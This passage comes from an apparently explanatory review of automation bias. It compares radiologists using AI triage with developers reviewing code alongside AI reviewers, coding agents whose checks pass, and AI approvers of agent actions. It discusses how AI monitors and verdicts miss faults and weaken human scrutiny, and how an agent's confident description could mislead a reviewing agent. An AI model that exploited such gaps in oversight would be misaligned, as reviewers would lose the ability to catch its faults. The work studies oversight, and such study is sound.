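Keeping the software's verdict on file seemed to make radiologists slightly more willing to follow it. The difference was statistically significant for needless CT scans (86.0% vs. 80.5%) but not for missed cancers (33.0% vs. 26.7%). Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing with a recorded verdict feels legally safer. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the pressure to agree may be greater in a hospital. Copilot's assessment also stays on the pull request, so a reviewer who approved a bad change could later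 point to it.

When the AI drew boxes on the scans it called abnormal, radiologists missed fewer cancers on the scans it falsely labelled "Normal", even though those had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes made the flagged scans less tiring to search and left radiologists with more attention for the others. If so, a triage tool that pointed to the suspicious lines in flagged changes would also help reviewers with the cleared ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same 90 X-rays three times, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

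### How much experience helps

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists at three levels of experience. The 27 participants assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

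When the suggestion was right, all three groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct on 19.8% of scans, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the very experienced on 45.5%. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America. Dratsch told the society that the effect on this group was a surprise.

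Nobody read the scans without AI, so the study can't show how many of the 12 scans with wrong advice the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. The difference of 37 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much wrong advice lowers an expert's accuracy. Picking the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall someone. The review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the system was simulated. A radiologist working with a real product would meet far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and might become more trusting or better at spotting them.

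Experience helped most clearly in resisting false alarms. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists shifted towards it significantly more than the other two groups did. A 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same pattern. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable, but only seven of 30 after it had falsely reported an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions.

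Experience may protect readers less against false clearances than against false marks. Taib's readers typically had 14 years of experience and handled the false marks well, but their catches fell by almost half when the AI left a cancer unmarked. An expert can examine a falsely marked spot and may recognise harmless tissue, but a missing mark leaves no particular spot to check. If the same holds for software, senior engineers will be good at dismissing an AI reviewer's silly complaints, and their team may wrongly conclude that they are also good at noticing when it clears something it shouldn't.

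Radiologists usually don't follow false recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms with some deliberately wrong advice. They followed the wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to the outlet's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### The Swedish screening trial

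Reader experiments are designed to study software errors. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, instead tested how a whole screening programme performs with AI. It ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before every session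 to decide which group's scans to read.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They were instructed to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A low score was therefore both a routing label, because it removed the second reader, and an advisory label, because the remaining reader could see it.

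The main results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

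| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less work. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the plausible range was from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its safety standard but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

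Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group's interval cancer rate corresponds to only about 11 fewer cases (82 against 93). Women were assigned to the groups at random, so similar numbers in each should have had cancer. Most of the extra cancers found were therefore probably tumours that would have stayed unnoticed beyond the follow-up period. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment for some women. The share in the table's fifth row counts these tumours as successes, so interval cancers are the stricter test of whether less reading did harm.

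### The bias was deliberate

The MASAI researchers expected and wanted the score to influence radiologists. Lång and colleagues write that their aim was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Knowing that a scan is low-risk should make a radiologist less likely to raise a false alarm, and knowing that it is high-risk should make them less likely to dismiss a suspicious spot.

After the first 80,000 women, the researchers concluded that no harmful automation bias had appeared, because the false positive rate had not risen. But that rate tests only for excessive compliance with flags. Radiologists who relied too heavily on low scores would miss cancers without raising the false positive rate, and might even lower it.

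The same report shows how the cancers found in the AI group were spread across the scores.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer takes some 100 hours among the scans with the lowest scores and about half an hour among scans that score 10, even with two people reading each of those. The gap in the invented code example was smaller, 31 hours against about one, so the Swedish figures show that real triage can separate risky cases from safe ones more sharply than the example did.

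The table doesn't show how many cancers a radiologist would have found in the lowest group without seeing the score. The control scans never received scores, so there is no comparison. Running the AI on those scans afterwards would provide one, and would be the nearest thing to a direct test of an advisory clearance in real working conditions.

### Misled readers in a better programme

The reader experiments and the trial are compatible, because the net effect of the marks depends on how many cancers the AI misses. In Taib's test set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers, and readers' catch rate fell by 32 percentage points when the AI left a cancer unmarked. To offset that loss, their catch rate for marked cancers would have to rise by 17 points. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, a rise of less than 4 points would offset the same 32-point drop.

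The AI in the Swedish trial is probably somewhere between the two. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier scan, so a low score does not always mean the AI overlooked something.

The radiologists also used their own judgment about the women the AI rated as highest risk. They were told to recall everyone in this extra-high-risk group except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39%. If they had followed the instruction, they would have made several hundred more recalls.

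The Swedish programme also started with two radiologists per scan, so it could drop one. According to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, a second radiologist finds about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or 23 in a group of 53,000. Dropping the second reading where cancers are rarest misses only some of those, and the AI's help with the remaining scans more than made up for the loss. Many code changes have only one human reviewer. To copy the Swedish arrangement, a software team would have to keep that reviewer on the cleared changes and add a second for the flagged ones, which would increase the total work.

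Software that improves average results can still harm particular patients. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a chapter in a handbook on medical images, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the design problem as balancing gains for some patients against damage to others. In screening, the harm from missing one tumour is at least roughly comparable to the benefit of catching another. Harmful code changes vary far more in the damage they do, which a simple count of catches ignores.

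### Learning about the misses

Radiologists find out fairly soon whether a recall was justified, because it leads to further tests, including a biopsy where necessary. Hernström and colleagues think this feedback may have improved the results during the trial. The increase in detection was 20% in the report on the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, perhaps because radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it as their recalls proved right. But those tests only follow up scans that someone found suspicious, so a radiologist could see many flags confirmed and learn nothing about the clearances. Lång and colleagues also warn that if studies show AI is safe in screening, radiologists may come to rely on it too much over time.

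Screening programmes can check radiologists' clearances using interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next scheduled one. Sweden records diagnoses in regional cancer registries, and researchers can link these to screening records, including those of women whose scans were cleared. Other radiologists can then check whether the tumour was visible on the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) did this for 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme. They classed 37 (31%) as potentially missed and found no visible sign of cancer in the other 82. A programme can therefore separate its radiologists' mistakes from cancers that nobody could have seen, although it may have to wait two years to do so.

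Even this may be too slow to catch a sudden decline in the software. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns that experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update. She recommends that every institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans from its own population. The Swedish trial used one version of its AI throughout, whereas GitHub changed how Copilot reviews code several times in autumn 2026.

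Code review has no equivalent of the cancer registry. Engineers can often trace a crash back to the change that caused it, but a missing permission check may never cause a crash, and an intruder who uses it has good reason to hide it. An attacker can also keep revising a change until the triage clears it, which has no parallel in tumours. A team could still record each change's label and look it up whenever someone found a fault. That would give the team a minimum number of wrongly cleared changes, but not the total.

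## Developers reviewing code with an automated review in hand

In an experiment much like the mammogram studies, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) gave 29 developers programs with planted faults and compared what the developers found with and without an automated review. All but one were professionals, and they had been programming for 11.4 years on average. The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of reviewing.

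The study used six small programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, each in a Java and a Python version. The 12 versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and the researchers planted 48 issues in them. About seven in ten issues made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The rest made the code do the wrong thing, such as using base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers in a number converter.

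Developers did some reviews without an existing review to start from. For others, they started with a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked only for "a detailed code review" of the program. In a third condition, they started with a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers it was automatic, to see how people would treat a perfect tool. The supplied comments were already attached to the code, and developers could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition.

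| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Review naming every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the automated review (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

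### More comments, but no more of the planted faults

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from one of these reviews reported half of the planted issues, the same share as developers who started without one. Those who started from GPT-4's review kept most of the issues it listed, so their reviews were longer, but the additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. Planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found by hand averaged 1.8, and other issues that GPT-4 reported averaged 1.6.

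Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review helped people find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. Their high-severity issues are the planted ones, most of which were maintenance problems, so the result provides little evidence about security holes. Their statistical model estimates that GPT-4's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but with so few reviews the true effect could be anything from roughly halving the odds to doubling them.

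In the experiment in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), developers found as many planted issues with an AI review as without one, even though the review had already identified 42% of them. This shows that the developers gained little from the review. The paper goes too far in calling it "counterproductive" as a starting point.

Developers who started from an automated review took about a quarter of an hour longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was right. Their confidence hardly changed. So these developers did not treat the automated review as a reason to finish early, but they were in a study and had no other changes waiting.

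### Where the comments went

Each developer commented on about as many lines with an automated review as without one. But developers who started from the same automated review tended to choose the same lines more often than developers who worked without one, so the total number of different lines commented on fell from 484 without the review to 371 with it. In the Java number converter, three developers working by hand reported eight issues on lines that only one of the three commented on. Three who started from GPT-4's review reported only three such issues.

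Tufano and colleagues take this as evidence that the review drew developers' attention to the places it flagged. Comments are an indirect measure of attention, since a developer may read a line carefully without commenting on it. Still, the pattern matches eye-tracking data from radiologists, who looked longer at marked areas and covered less of the remaining tissue.

A second approval is worth less when both reviewers start with the same automated comments, because the second reviewer will notice less of what the first missed.

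The number of faults that developers missed because of GPT-4's review depends on how far its findings overlap with what people find on their own. If the two were unrelated, a developer who accepted GPT-4's correct comments and otherwise reviewed as usual would have found 42% of the planted issues plus half of the remaining 58%, or 71% in total. Developers actually found 50%, which would suggest a loss of about 21 percentage points. But if GPT-4 named only issues that people would have found anyway, 50% is the most that could be expected, and the review caused no loss. More recent data on the overlap, discussed below, suggest that there was a real loss.

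### What a single earlier comment does

Reviewers also see each other's comments, which was a concern before AI reviewers were common. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether a comment about one bug makes the next reviewer overlook others. Their 85 participants, most of them programmers with at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed one of two Java changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one bug of another. About half the participants saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers counted how many participants found the other two bugs.

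| Bug left to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Comment about a missing check for an empty ("null") input** | | |
| Second bug of that type | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Bug of the other type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| **Comment about a mishandled corner case** | | |
| Second bug of that type | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Bug of the other type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about the null input had a large effect, and most reviewers who saw it found the second case. Reviewers don't usually look for this fault, because they expect the code that supplies the input to have checked it. The corner-case comment made no significant difference, probably because reviewers look for such bugs anyway. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs.

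The evidence for the reminder effect is convincing, but the evidence against distraction is weaker. In each of the two changes, reviewers who saw a comment were less likely to find the bug of the other type. Across both changes, they found it 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the other reviewers. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but with this many participants, the data are also compatible with a true loss of 20 points. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would show at most a trivial effect, which seems too confident given that the rate for one of the bugs fell from 82% to 67%.

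The two experiments' results may also differ because one gave people a single comment and the other gave them a list of nine, spread over a whole program. A single comment clearly leaves most of the review to do, but a list of nine looks like a finished review, and a developer may feel that all that remains is to check it. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### When the software finds more than the person

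McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI got a better result from a similar arrangement in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT, and paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review the same kind of code. CriticGPT alone caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked without them.

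The reviews that OpenAI's contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. People in both experiments mostly worked through the issues the software had flagged, so what they caught depended heavily on how much it had found. OpenAI's contractors gained, even though they added little, because their automated review flagged more planted issues than they could find by themselves, while the one given to Tufano's developers flagged fewer. However, CriticGPT was evaluated on short pieces of code, where a reviewer has fewer other places to look than in a real pull request.

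### Naming a fault is different from approving a change

In all of these experiments, the software or an earlier reviewer pointed out particular faults, and the researchers looked at what happened to the faults nobody had pointed out. Reviewers may miss those because the comments draw their attention elsewhere. A "ready to approve" label doesn't direct attention to any part of the code, but reviewers may miss faults because it reassures them. The experiments didn't test that effect, although they are sometimes read as evidence that reviewers relax when software tells them a change is fine.

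Steering is evidence about reassurance only if developers read an absence of comments as a sign that the code is sound. Some of Tufano's developers may have done so. GPT-4 also mixed approval into its comments, describing the logic of one method as "sound". Its review of the Python stopwatch program, which contained four planted issues, reported none, so it was in effect a clearance. But each program had only about two reviewers per condition, too few to show whether that review made anyone less careful.

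Some of Spadini's participants, when asked why they had missed a corner-case bug, said they had assumed that the tests covered all such cases. This is a more direct hint that a reassuring automated signal, here a passing test, can lead people to check less. But the participants gave this explanation only afterwards, and nobody reviewed the same change without tests for comparison.

More recent work does not fill this gap. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners and found that they looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated. However, the label concerned who wrote the code, and the researchers chose not to measure how many planted faults people found. The X-ray experiment with false "Normal" labels is still the closest evidence on the effect of reassurance.

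### How accurate AI reviewers are now

Tufano and colleagues gave GPT-4, an old model, only a one-sentence request. Today's review agents search the whole repository and can run the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. They counted a bug as caught if one of the agent's top five comments identified it.

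The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. So the finding that an AI review doesn't help people catch additional serious bugs may well be out of date. The finding that people concentrate on the problems the AI points out is about human behaviour, and a better model gives people more reason to concentrate on those problems.

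Half of the benchmark's bugs came from comments that human reviewers made before the change merged, and people found the other half only after the merge. The best agent caught 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second. The second figure is more useful for judging a safety label because it covers bugs that had already got past a person. Unlike GitHub's estimates for Copilot, the benchmark includes some bugs that everyone missed at first, though not bugs that nobody has found yet.

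In the same data, human reviewers had caught 55% of the bugs that the agent found and 36% of those it missed. Bugs that the software misses are therefore harder for people too, but people still catch many of them. If human and automated reviews overlapped to a similar degree on Tufano's programs, developers who reviewed as usual and also accepted GPT-4's correct comments would have found about 66% of the planted issues instead of 50%. This estimate is rough because it applies data on one set of bugs and models to another.

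Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This assumes that people still find everything they would have found without the agent, which Tufano's experiment gives reason to doubt. If people stopped looking and only passed on the agent's correct comments, the total would be 71.9%. Lost scrutiny could therefore let through at most about 10 more bugs in every 100, while the agent alone catches 22 more than the human reviewers do. The human rate of 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so the margin in a real team could be quite different. But as with the mammograms, lost scrutiny does less damage on average when the software misses less.

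People are most needed in the cases where agents score below their average. Agents did worse on large changes, which are the ones a busy reviewer would most like to hand over. They were much better at spotting bugs visible in the changed lines than bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project. The missing permission check in the invented shop example is the harder kind, because a reviewer has to know that other pages have one. On another 800 tasks from two private code bases at one large company, where these harder bugs were more common, performance was up to 25.5% lower.

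When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but misjudged the code. Across all runs, they opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time, commented on that file 80.2% of the time and identified the bug 56.2% of the time. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. An agent that writes a faulty change and describes it confidently could unintentionally mislead a reviewing agent in the same way.

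### How often an approving verdict is wrong

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured verdicts, which are closer to an advisory label than the comments Yang's benchmark measures. They had three newer Claude models pass or fail 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong.

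| Model | Wrong changes passed at low effort | Wrong changes passed at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even the best setting therefore caught only 55% of the wrong changes. In the invented example with 20 harmful changes, the triage had to catch 60% for labels to break even. The comparison is harsh on the models because the sample contains only faults that ordinary tests missed, but those are the faults left for a human reviewer once the tests have passed.

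The verdicts carried some information. The models rejected correct changes in only about 9% of reviews. According to Shen and colleagues, 16.7% of agents' Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, or about one in six. At these error rates, about one in 11 of the changes that Opus approved at high effort would still be wrong. A reviewer has some reason to worry less about such a change, but a much weaker reason than in the invented example, where only one cleared change in 220 was harmful.

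The changes counted as wrong were not necessarily harmful, and 32 of the 55 may not even have been wrong, because the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to approve or block changes, although the company would have little to gain from finding that its reviewers pass so many wrong changes.

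## Programmers overseeing a coding agent whose checks pass

A reviewer who opens an agent's pull request often sees that its tests have passed, and can easily read that as "probably safe". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when the checks pass but the code is wrong.

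Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task they asked the agent for one function, and the agent wrote its code straight into the file. Automatic pre-merge checks then tested the code. Participants couldn't see what the checks covered, but their code had to pass before they could submit it. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

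The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. In the remaining two, a cruder defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong.

One task was to calculate each club member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The checks passed even though the agent's code treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, the code gave a total of $40 instead of zero.

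### How 43 defects got through

Participants repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They noticed four more but failed to fix them. When the checks failed, participants readily identified the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues give no repair rate for those tasks, but one would be weak evidence of scrutiny, because a comment pointed to the problem and participants couldn't finish until the checks passed.

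The researchers traced what each participant did before handing in code with a silent defect.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the passing checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

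Generic checks were by far the most common way to fail. Participants reran the example that came with the task, or asked the agent to "check" its code without specifying what to look for. In the billing task, an example without refunds gives the right total every time. Asking the agent can help, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect.

In five attempts, participants thought about what could go wrong in that specific task but never ran a test that could reveal the defect. For example, a participant might test whether the billing code left out cancelled charges. The code did this correctly, so the test would pass and give the participant one more reason to trust the code. The participant could find the defect only by running a test with a refund or by reading the code.

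In another five attempts, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not understand it. This may happen more often when the AI itself supplies the evidence. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are computer-testable statements about what a piece of code does. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

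Whether participants caught a defect also depended heavily on the task. Nine of 12 repaired the billing defect, but only one of 12 repaired a defect in a timetable task. The timetable code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes that ran back to back, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The checks passed in both tasks, so the difficulty of the fault clearly mattered.

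### Confidence, time and eye movements

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect in place, they chose 4 or 5. Their average confidence in those 43 attempts was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than in attempts where they had repaired the defect. A team therefore can't find its bad approvals by asking reviewers which ones they feel unsure about.

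Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes must have been spent on the repair itself, so the difference in search time was smaller. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time in successful attempts and 43% in unsuccessful ones. They were probably reading or thinking during these pauses, which software that tracks reviewers' keystrokes could wrongly record as idleness.

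Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, but the results were inconsistent. Overall, participants made fewer eye fixations per minute in successful attempts (147) than in unsuccessful ones (167). But the 16 people with one success and one failure made about seven more fixations per minute in their successful attempt. These figures cover the whole task and don't show how long anyone looked at the faulty line. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones.

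### Experience, feedback and earlier failures

Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people repaired. People who often delegated work to agents had apparently not learned to notice this kind of mistake, perhaps because they seldom find out about the ones they miss.

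After three tasks, participants in this experiment saw how their solutions had performed in a broader set of tests. The share of silent defects they repaired then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do some checking of their own (92% and 91%), but they aimed their checks better and more often understood the results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the experiment had no group that went through both rounds without feedback to test this. One participant said the results had suggested "a trap in the questions", which was a reasonable suspicion given that a third of the tasks had silent defects.

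A visible failure might also make people more alert. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's scrutiny and that a single success ended it. But participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round repaired about 39%. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen to roughly that level, not to 9%. Only six people were in the group with the intervening task, so chance probably explains much of the drop, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

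The idea that success reduces checking came up when the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. One said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Six tasks are too few to test whether this happens over months of good results.

### Did the passing checks cause the misses?

The experiment puts s, the catch rate for wrongly cleared changes in the earlier formula, at about 39% for these defects. Because every task had checks, it can't show how many of the same defects these people would have caught without a pass. Comparing passed checks with failed ones doesn't help, since the defects were different and a comment gave away the cruder ones.

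Without checks, participants might have tested the code more carefully. One said that after the tests and the pre-merge check passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But participants might instead have spent their time looking for the crude errors that the checks rule out, and missed just as many subtle ones. In 65 of the 71 attempts they did something beyond the required check, so they rarely stopped checking altogether after a pass. If a pass did harm, it was probably by making participants think a weak check was enough.

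Shortly before starting, participants read a warning that the checks were limited, but it did not prevent the misses. Every participant got the warning, so there was no comparison group without it. The warning was at least as clear as GitHub's advice to validate Copilot's feedback.

Developers describe themselves as more demanding than this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were less inclined to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence when an AI had written the change. For AI-written changes, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient, compared with 29% for human-written changes. Such reasoning exposes the billing defect. But these are self-reports, and most of Dissanayake's participants also felt they had checked enough.

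The laboratory setting may have made participants more careless. One admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. But it may also have made them more careful, because they had asked for the code themselves and had a list of its requirements. A colleague reviewing someone else's pull request may know much less about what the code should do, and so may find it harder to think of a test that would expose a fault.

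### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly shown or withheld an advisory "safe" verdict on agents' changes or actions and then measured how many harmful ones people catch. Several recent experiments come close.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's test of how people respond to a coding agent's permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, which lets software approve or block actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

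Auto mode would have allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers, who saw no "safe" verdict, stopped only six of those. Even if a "probably safe" label had made them approve all 116, they would have missed only six more.

That calculation may not apply to people protecting their own files. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The calculation may not apply to code review either, because people seem to check code more carefully than actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

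In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested what happens when software removes the prompts for harmless actions. The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34 decided on every action. For another group of 44, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the assigned tasks.

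People who saw all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven harmful actions, and people who saw only ten blocked 53.9%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of the improvement a designer would hope for, even though the second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight. In the formula, this corresponds to f staying at or below h even when the triage flags every harmful action. Some people may simply have wanted the lounge pass, though, and the prompts did not warn them that an action was suspicious. The cleared actions also ran without review, so Yan tested a routing label rather than an advisory one.

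In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomised a coding agent's advice. Fifty professional analysts worked through a dataset with the agent and made four decisions about how to analyse it. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the half expected if the advice had no influence. This is strong evidence that a coding agent's advice changes what experts do. But both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the agent argued for its choice, whereas a bare label comes with no argument.

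The closest existing design may be an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision labelled as written by either a person or an AI. Some revisions were incorrect. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A researcher could adapt this design by showing half the developers a "probably safe" label and the rest no verdict, with the same faulty revisions in both groups.

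## Fact-checkers given a verdict, its reasons or only the evidence

A team that adds safety triage also has to choose whether reviewers see the software's verdict, the reasons behind it, or only the material the software collected. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind, with participants who checked facts rather than code. Everyone who had the AI's help also read several warnings that it could be wrong, so the experiment shows how people treat a verdict presented as advice.

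### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as the truth.

Google DeepMind also trained a model to check the sentences. The model split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and threw out runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", that was the answer, with a confidence of 61%. Confidence could not fall below 50%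 because there were only two possible verdicts.

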